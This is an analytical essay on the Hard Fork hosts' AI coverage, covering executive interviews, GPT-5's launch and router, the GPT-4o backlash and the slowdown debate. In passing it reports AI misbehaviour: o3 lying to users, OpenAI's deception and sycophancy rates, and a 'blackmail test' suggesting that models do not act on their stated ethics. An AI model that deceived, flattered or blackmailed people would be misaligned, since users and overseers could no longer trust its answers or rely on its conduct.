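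The toughest questions to Hassabis concerned AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. A fast model proposes many variations, a stronger one selects the promising ones, and the next round starts from those. Google had used it to design chips, schedule work in its data centres and speed up matrix multiplication, a basic operation in training AI. Hassabis said the system worked only in fields such as maths and coding, where a computer can check the answer. One host had noticed that AlphaEvolve's designers got better results by letting the model hallucinate, and Hassabis agreed that in this setting you could call it imagination.

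A safety researcher had complained to one of the hosts that Google used AlphaEvolve internally for months before telling anyone. If it did the same with a much more powerful system, the public might not find out that AGI existed. Hassabis answered that AlphaEvolve still had a person in the loop and only improved existing tasks by some percentage points. When the host pointed out that Google had been using the system, not just testing it, Hassabis said he didn't know the details. That left the complaint unanswered, although he was probably right that this system posed little danger. He also said that safety would become "very serious in two, three years' time" as AI agents grew more capable, and that the industry had yet to agree on benchmarks for it.

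### Will scaling be enough?

In the episode *The Tech Behind Signalgate + Dwarkesh Patel's "Scaling Era"* (28 March 2025), the hosts asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why bigger models should keep getting better, the question behind Marcus's dispute with Newton. Patel had just published a book of interviews with the people building AI, and he didn't think any of them had a good answer. The best explanation he had heard was that intelligence is a hodgepodge of many small programs for spotting patterns. A small model might learn to recognise a cat, and a larger one has room for more abstract ideas, such as the structure of time. He admitted that this was "hand-wavy". It is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict which ability will appear at what size.

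Roose wasn't sure that intelligence was only pattern matching and suggested that a sense of right and wrong might need something more. Patel replied that GPT-4 and Claude already had a sense of ethics. When Roose said they had got it from training, Patel asked who had trained Roose. This is a fair reply to the idea that ethics can't come from training, but it doesn't show that a model that gives good moral answers will also act on them. The blackmail test cast doubt on that two months later.

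Patel was more cautious about timing. He thought it reasonable to doubt that AGI would arrive in two or three years, because staying coherent on one task for a month might take a kind of skill the models lacked. Five or ten years seemed plausible to him. He dismissed only people who said it would never happen, and accused them of much the same goalpost-moving that Scott Alexander had described. Patel noted that Aristotle thought reasoning was what made people human, and that reasoning was among the first things the models had learned.

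Hassabis also thought AGI would most likely arrive in five to ten years, using a demanding definition of AGI as a system that can do everything the human brain can do. He named two gaps. The first was invention, because he thought coming up with a conjecture as important as the Riemann hypothesis was much harder than solving one. The second was consistency. An ordinary person could easily find silly mistakes in the systems of 2025, and he wanted experts to struggle to find any. He didn't know how many new breakthroughs this would take, so Google was scaling up its existing methods while looking for new ones.

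The hosts also asked Hassabis about an objection from Karen Hao, a journalist and recent guest, who argued that the industry doesn't need enormous general models and could build small, specialised ones like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hassabis supported building more systems like AlphaFold, but said that Google makes its small general models by training them on the output of large ones, so it needs both. That is a good technical reason to build some large models, but it doesn't establish how large they need to be or whether they are worth the energy and money, which was the rest of Hao's objection.

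The developers agreed less on this question than Roose's account of the AI companies suggested. Roose described people who said they needed only more data and training exercises to automate office work. Hassabis, who had as much inside information as anyone, thought they might need another breakthrough. He also said that coding agents "can't do things on their own", but a week later Krieger described Claude working alone for seven hours.

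Patel suggested judging the companies by what they did. If they truly expected AGI soon, he said, they would care less about chatbot market share, since a fully automated remote worker would be worth tens of trillions of dollars. Almost none of them were AGI-pilled by that test. Newton had heard someone make the same argument about Google. The test doesn't rely on what executives say, but a company that expects AGI in ten years still needs something to sell in the meantime.

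### Altman and Lightcap before GPT-5

The last of these interviews took place in June 2025 at Hard Fork's first live show, in San Francisco, before an audience of 700. The guests were Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Altman had recently written that "the takeoff has started". He told the hosts that OpenAI had no secret superintelligence, but that many years of extreme progress were "pretty much on lock" and would bring models capable of meaningful scientific and AI research.

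One host objected that agents had become very good at coding but had made less progress elsewhere. Altman replied that a system that can write code can make many other things happen. He looked forward to having copies of o3 constantly working in the background, so he would wake up to drafted replies to the night's emails. The other host found o3 very useful but said it lied more than earlier models, like a "crafty, shifty assistant". Altman conceded that the problem had got a little worse between o1 and o3. He blamed OpenAI's inexperience with aligning reasoning models and promised that the next version would be much better.

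The admission is more credible than the promise, because Altman had no commercial reason to exaggerate a fault in his own product. The promise was at least specific enough for users to check when GPT-5 arrived. Altman was also candid about people who fall into delusions while talking to ChatGPT. When the hosts proposed a blunt warning that the user is not talking to God, he said OpenAI hadn't worked out how to get any warning through to someone on the edge of a psychotic break.

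The hosts also asked executives at one company about claims made by another. Amodei had just said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Lightcap said OpenAI worked with all kinds of businesses and had "no evidence of this", and that he hoped Amodei, as a scientist, would go by the evidence. The hosts answered that junior programmers had written to the show about losing their jobs. Altman accepted that some kinds of work would disappear, painfully and faster than in earlier technological shifts, but expected people to find new things to do. Both Lightcap and Amodei could have been right, since Lightcap was describing the present and Amodei was predicting the future. Neither claim settled the question, and each suited the image of the speaker's company.

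### Conflicts of interest and the critics

The hosts repeated their disclosures on all three of the May and June shows. Google is an investor in Anthropic, so Newton's connection through his boyfriend involved two of the companies they covered. Roose's employer, the Times, had accused both OpenAI and Microsoft in a lawsuit of infringing its copyright in training AI models. At the live show, Altman and Lightcap walked on stage before their introduction, and Altman asked whether the hosts were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". He objected that the Times wanted OpenAI to keep logs of users' chats, even chats that users had asked it to delete. He pressed Roose for an opinion, and Roose asked whether Altman was trying to get him fired. Altman later apologised by email.

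Newton had a personal reason to go easy on Anthropic, while Roose's employer was OpenAI's opponent in court. Disclosing these ties lets listeners allow for them, but it does less to address the hosts' need to stay on good terms with companies whose executives they want to interview. Roose joked about this at Google, saying the two of them must have "behaved ourselves at I.O.", since Google had made Hassabis available.

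Access also gives a company free publicity, even when its executive is giving a warning. Fortune (2026) described a later essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI as both a call to action and a marketing message, because many of the precautions he recommends also make Claude more reliable for business customers. The article didn't accuse him of insincerity. A warning can be sincere and still help sales, so interviewers need evidence from outside the company. The hosts had some, including the o3 replications, Hao's argument and the safety researcher's complaint.

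In July 2025 the hosts played voice notes from their critics, including Brian Merchant, who had previously urged them to invite more people critical of AI. In his Blood in the Machine post about the segment, *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against*, Merchant wrote that a producer had asked him for a short critique. Roose joked that he would agree only if he could brand Merchant with "FEEL THE AGI". Merchant accepted, provided he could brand Roose with "THE LUDDITES WERE RIGHT".

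No transcript of the segment has been found, and the fullest description is in *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork* by Max Long, a listener it failed to win over. Long says the critics objected to a drift towards boosterism and to the hosts' confidence that AGI was near and would be good for humanity. He says the hosts explained why they still thought their approach was rational and accepted almost none of the criticism. He thought it telling that they had dealt with it in a single segment, and wrote that most of the critics' points did not come up in later episodes. He concluded that the hosts were "too close to, or even too invested in, their subject matter".

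Some of this is unfair. Newton repeatedly argued for slower timelines than Roose's, and Roose spent much of the Claude 4 episode worrying about a "bloodbath" for young workers, which doesn't resemble corporate marketing. But that worry still takes the companies' forecasts largely at face value. Long's complaint about who gets to speak is stronger. Five executives from three AI companies came on between February and June to discuss their own products. The hosts also put Hao's objection to Hassabis, but they did so two months before the segment, so it doesn't answer Long's claim about what happened afterwards. Long names no later episodes either. He also says he learned a lot from the show at first, often from its interviews with people like Hassabis and Amodei.

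## Hands-on testing and user reaction: GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than two months after Altman appeared at the live show. The hosts had first discussed GPT-4o's voice and the original o3 before they could use them. They could try GPT-5 before their episode came out, and so could a large share of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

### What OpenAI released

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 is a system of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that sends each question to one of the two. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether the answer needs tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as which answers users prefer, when they manually switch models, and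 whether answers are correct. Smaller "mini" versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3 and several other models as the default for all signed-in users. Free users therefore got a reasoning model, many for the first time.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools on AIME 2025, a competition maths exam, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, o3 scored 88.9% on the maths exam and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on the software tasks. OpenAI ran 477 of the software tasks, so GPT-5's lead over Claude was about two tasks, too few to mean much.

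The figures on honesty matter more here because Altman had promised the hosts in June that the next model would lie less than o3. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a large sample of conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, the share of deceptive responses fell from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5. By OpenAI's own tests, Altman kept his promise, although about one response in fifty was still deceptive. These results are for GPT-5's reasoning model, which paying users could select themselves. Everyone else had to rely on the router or tell GPT-5 to think hard.

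### The hosts' first impressions

Hard Fork's *GPT-5 Arrives, and We Try the New Alexa+* (2025) came out on 8 August. No transcript is available. The official description says the hosts drew on their initial testing and a press briefing with Altman, but not what they asked the model, what impressed them or what they doubted. It does say that Alexa+ left them "underwhelmed" and that they took their complaints to Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president responsible for it. In the one line quoted from the GPT-5 discussion, an unnamed speaker repeats Altman's remarks that the model was "a major upgrade" and that "we're not at A.G.I. yet." It is unclear from this line whether the hosts agreed with either remark.

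Newton gave his own view on launch day in *GPT-5 is alive*, published in his newsletter, Platformer. At the briefing he attended, Altman called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI" but said it does not keep learning from what it encounters after release, which he thought an AGI should do. This is useful because it gives outsiders a definite test, which GPT-5 fails regardless of its benchmark scores. Newton thought Altman had balanced promoting the model with admitting its limits.

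Newton imagined that, for free users, GPT-5 would feel like a new iPhone after a few years with an old one, "meaningfully improved across lots of dimensions" but "still just an iPhone." He said he had had a variety of good experiences with it that day but didn't describe them. He relied mostly on reviewers to whom OpenAI had given early access. Simon Willison called it "my new favorite model" and found that it rarely made mistakes, though he didn't think it was a dramatic departure.

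Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, photographed a passage from a novel and asked GPT-5 what was happening in it. The model sometimes confidently made things up, but it answered correctly when he told it to "think longer". This fits OpenAI's figures and exposes a weakness in the design. The router has to identify questions that the fast model will get wrong, and if it misses one, the user has to spot it.

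On coding, Shipper rated GPT-5 a very good programmer but a step back from Anthropic's Claude Code, and the developer Mckay Wrigley said the contest was "not close". The chief executive of the coding company Cursor called GPT-5 the smartest model his team had seen, but he said so on OpenAI's livestream. Newton disclosed his connection to Anthropic at the top of the column, and a reader might wonder whether it influenced his choice of quotes, which favours Claude. The near tie on SWE-bench suggests he was fair to OpenAI when he wrote that GPT-5 hadn't leapfrogged its rivals.

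Newton's argument about the charts was weaker. During the livestream, OpenAI showed a graph of "coding deception" in which GPT-5's bar, labelled 50.0%, was shorter than o3's, labelled 47.4%. Taken at face value, the GPT-5 figure would also have contradicted OpenAI's claim that the model was less deceptive than o3 across the board. OpenAI corrected its charts and apologised for the "chart crime". Newton thought the charts underscored Shipper's point about hallucination, but a bad chart is evidence of a rushed presentation. It would be evidence about the model only if GPT-5 had drawn it, which Newton didn't claim.

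Newton most praised a safety method called "safe completions". Earlier models had mostly learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its guidelines allow, which may mean a partial or very general answer. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for technical details about setting off fireworks. GPT-5 declines to give instructions for igniting them but explains what it can help with. Newton compared this to social networks learning to do more with a bad post than delete it or leave it up, and called the method a meaningful step forward, at least in theory.

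Newton also warned readers that release day is the worst time to review a new model. He had needed months of using models from three companies to decide that o3 was best for most of his purposes. Waiting that long is sensible, but a weekly podcast can't do it when an episode is due the next morning.

### The backlash

GPT-5's router didn't work properly at first, and Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, covered the fault and OpenAI's fix. Two people could ask "GPT-5" the same question and get answers from different models without knowing it, so first-day testing was partly a test of the router, which matters when judging the early reviews. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*, noted on launch day that the simpler menu would suit most people but make it harder to see how OpenAI handled their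 questions.

Albergotti also reported that Altman said at the briefing that GPT-5 felt like something "I don't want to ever have to go back from." Many users immediately wanted the older models back. OpenAI had withdrawn them from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived, though businesses that paid by usage could still choose specific ones. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint when OpenAI's staff took questions on Reddit.

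In a second column, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Newton distinguished two reasons users were upset. Some were upset that OpenAI had disrupted how they worked, or seemed to be sending their questions to cheaper and weaker models, while others missed an older model's personality. One user wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, with a warmth that "felt... human." Newton himself had never become attached to GPT-4o or o3, and disliked their formulaic prose.

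OpenAI backed down within days. By Sunday 10 August, Altman had said that GPT-4o would return, paying users would get 3,000 reasoning queries a week, and ChatGPT would start to show which model was answering. He admitted that it had been a mistake to withdraw models people relied on.

OpenAI had some warning of this reaction. After the flattery episode in the spring, it had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on tests designed to draw them out. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch announcement that such a change can make users less satisfied. Some of the people who missed GPT-4o's warmth may have missed the flattery OpenAI had deliberately reduced, and Roose had worried about such attachment after the 2024 demonstration. But people with broken workflows also protested, and nobody had counted how many belonged to each group.

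Newton wanted AI companies to give at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, and to let users choose their model or at least see which one they had. He didn't trust the companies to choose for them, because "platforms are going to push us to the cheapest option whenever they can." The router does give OpenAI a reason to do this, since the fast model costs less to run and users can't easily tell what the slower one would have said. Newton also argued that any change to a product with hundreds of millions of users will anger some of them, and thought OpenAI could take the uproar as a badge of honour. That is a little generous to OpenAI, which could have avoided much of the anger by leaving the old models in the menu.

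The show returned to the subject on 15 August, in The New York Times' *GPT-5 Backlash + Perplexity C.E.O. Aravind Srinivas on the Browser Wars* (2025). According to its description, the episode covers the criticism, why it surprised OpenAI, and what it indicates about people's "deepening emotional relationships" with chatbots. There is no transcript, and Newton's column, which was on the episode's Hard Fork reading list, doesn't show what either host said on air. Still, the emphasis had clearly moved from what GPT-5 could do to how people felt about the model it replaced.

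Newton and nine other reporters had dinner with Altman and other OpenAI executives the evening before that episode came out. In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Newton called the dinner damage control but welcomed the chance to question executives on the record. He gave $200 to the Committee to Protect Journalists because paying for his meal would have been awkward. Altman said "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout", and that he had felt "not an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o. He insisted that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model, though even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 700,000 people.

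Altman also said that OpenAI's revenue from developers had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch. That is better evidence of the model's usefulness than the Reddit threads, since developers could have stayed with the older models. But the figure comes from the company's own chief executive, and many customers were presumably just trying the new model out during those two days.

By now Newton had a higher opinion of GPT-5 than he had on launch day, though a lower one of the launch itself. He called the model "clearly superior" to OpenAI's earlier models at coding, creative writing and other tasks, and wrote that it was often faster and seemed to hallucinate less.

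### Was progress slowing?

The disappointment also revived Newton's argument with Marcus from the previous winter. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and after more than two years many people expected GPT-5 to be a comparable jump.

Some of the best evidence for a slowdown came from inside OpenAI. Before the launch, the technology news site The Information reported that a model called Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that as late as June 2025 nothing in development seemed good enough to be called GPT-5. Newton quoted that reporting in his launch column. Albergotti quoted another passage, which described slowing gains over the previous 12 months and included a source's prediction that the improvement would be smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. These reports are valuable because they predate the backlash and draw on people who had seen the models, although readers can't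 check anonymous sources. Independent tests also gave some support, with GPT-5 trailing competing models on some measures of abstract reasoning, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*.

Other signs of trouble were weaker than they looked. Newton noted that people betting on which company would have the best model at the end of August now favoured Google over OpenAI. But those odds concern OpenAI's lead, and a company can lose its lead while the whole field speeds up. GPT-5's narrow margin over Claude is ambiguous for the same reason.

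The technology analyst Benedict Evans, by contrast, wrote in his newsletter of 10 August that GPT-5 put OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks and continued the steady improvement of language models, without a step change in capability. A week later, in *17 August 2025*, Evans (2025) blamed the backlash on the model's name and on Altman's loose talk of superintelligence. He suggested that people would have expected less if OpenAI had called the model 4.6.

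The release history supports him. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so much of the improvement people expected from "GPT-5" had already reached them under other names. The gains over o3 were respectable. On the maths exam, the share of wrong answers fell by about half, from 11.1% to 5.4%. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while producing 50 to 80% fewer tokens, and it charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens, against $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. Doing the same work for much less money is progress, but casual users with a favourite personality won't notice it.

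Altman, who was raising money on the expectation of further gains, denied that scaling had hit a wall. He told reporters that the scaling laws "absolutely still hold", that OpenAI kept finding new dimensions to scale, and that it could see "orders of magnitude more gains" ahead if it kept investing very heavily.

Both sides could accept most of these facts but disagreed about whether improvement had slowed. One release can't settle that, especially since OpenAI had shipped several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The evidence from August 2025 fits steady gains somewhat better, because the arguments for a slowdown relied heavily on comparing version numbers.

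Newton's view was closer to Evans's. On launch day he predicted "a fresh round of AI-is-hitting-a-wall discourse", which suggests he was weary of the argument. Within ten days he called the model clearly superior, but he never wrote that GPT-5 was a leap, and he didn't endorse Altman's forecast. Roose's position is unknown because the episode descriptions don't attribute a view to him.

On 22 August, in *Is This an A.I. Bubble?*, the show turned to AI's finances. Its reading list paired Newton's dinner column with an article about companies spending billions on AI without a return so far. Financial returns are less closely tied to technical progress than they may seem, since investors can lose money on models that keep improving and a company can profit from models that have stopped.

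### How the launch looks now

Opinion became gloomier in the second half of 2025, as forecasters pushed back their dates for AGI. Wiblin tried to explain why in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, which he recorded in January 2026. He still argued that the most radical pessimists were wrong and that even the "long" timelines were short. Opinion had already recovered by the time he published the recording.

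In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, dismissed AI agents as "slop". Two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Such a quick change of mind by a prominent programmer suggests that agents had become much more useful, and that the mood of the previous autumn, including the mood after GPT-5, deserved little weight.

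Revenue is a steadier measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's did. Revenue also measures what customers will pay for, which can lag behind or run ahead of what models can do. Still, a plateau in usefulness starting in August 2025 would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

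By August 2026, a year after people had argued about a slowdown, Wiblin was writing that evidence of acceleration had piled up. METR, which informs the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, later published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

None of this suggests that GPT-5 was a bigger advance than reviewers believed. Newton's comparison of the model to a new iPhone could be fair even if it was a poor way to predict the next year.

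Roose and Newton moved to a new show, Machine Gods, which NPR announced in September 2026 as a twice-weekly, video-first programme. They launched it in October, calling their approach "AI realism". According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they contrasted this approach with those of two groups, both of which they accused of self-interest. The first group is sceptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, who argue that flaws in language models will keep them from anything like superintelligence. The second is accelerationists who want the government to advance and spread the technology as fast as possible.

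This description of Marcus is fairer than the one he objected to in 2024, because it attributes to him a claim about language models rather than the belief that AI is fake. In 2024 Newton sided with the people who think AI is dangerous, but he and Roose now wrote that they had "always resisted being doomer journalists". They still promised to take seriously AI company employees' warnings about catastrophic risks, and for their second episode they invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

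"AI realism" doesn't commit the hosts to a forecast. They wrote that "nothing is inevitable", that dystopia wasn't preordained, and that they didn't expect the utopia some boosters had promised. Those statements are compatible with AGI in two years or in twenty. They also wanted to ask "what could go right?", a question they thought journalists asked too rarely.
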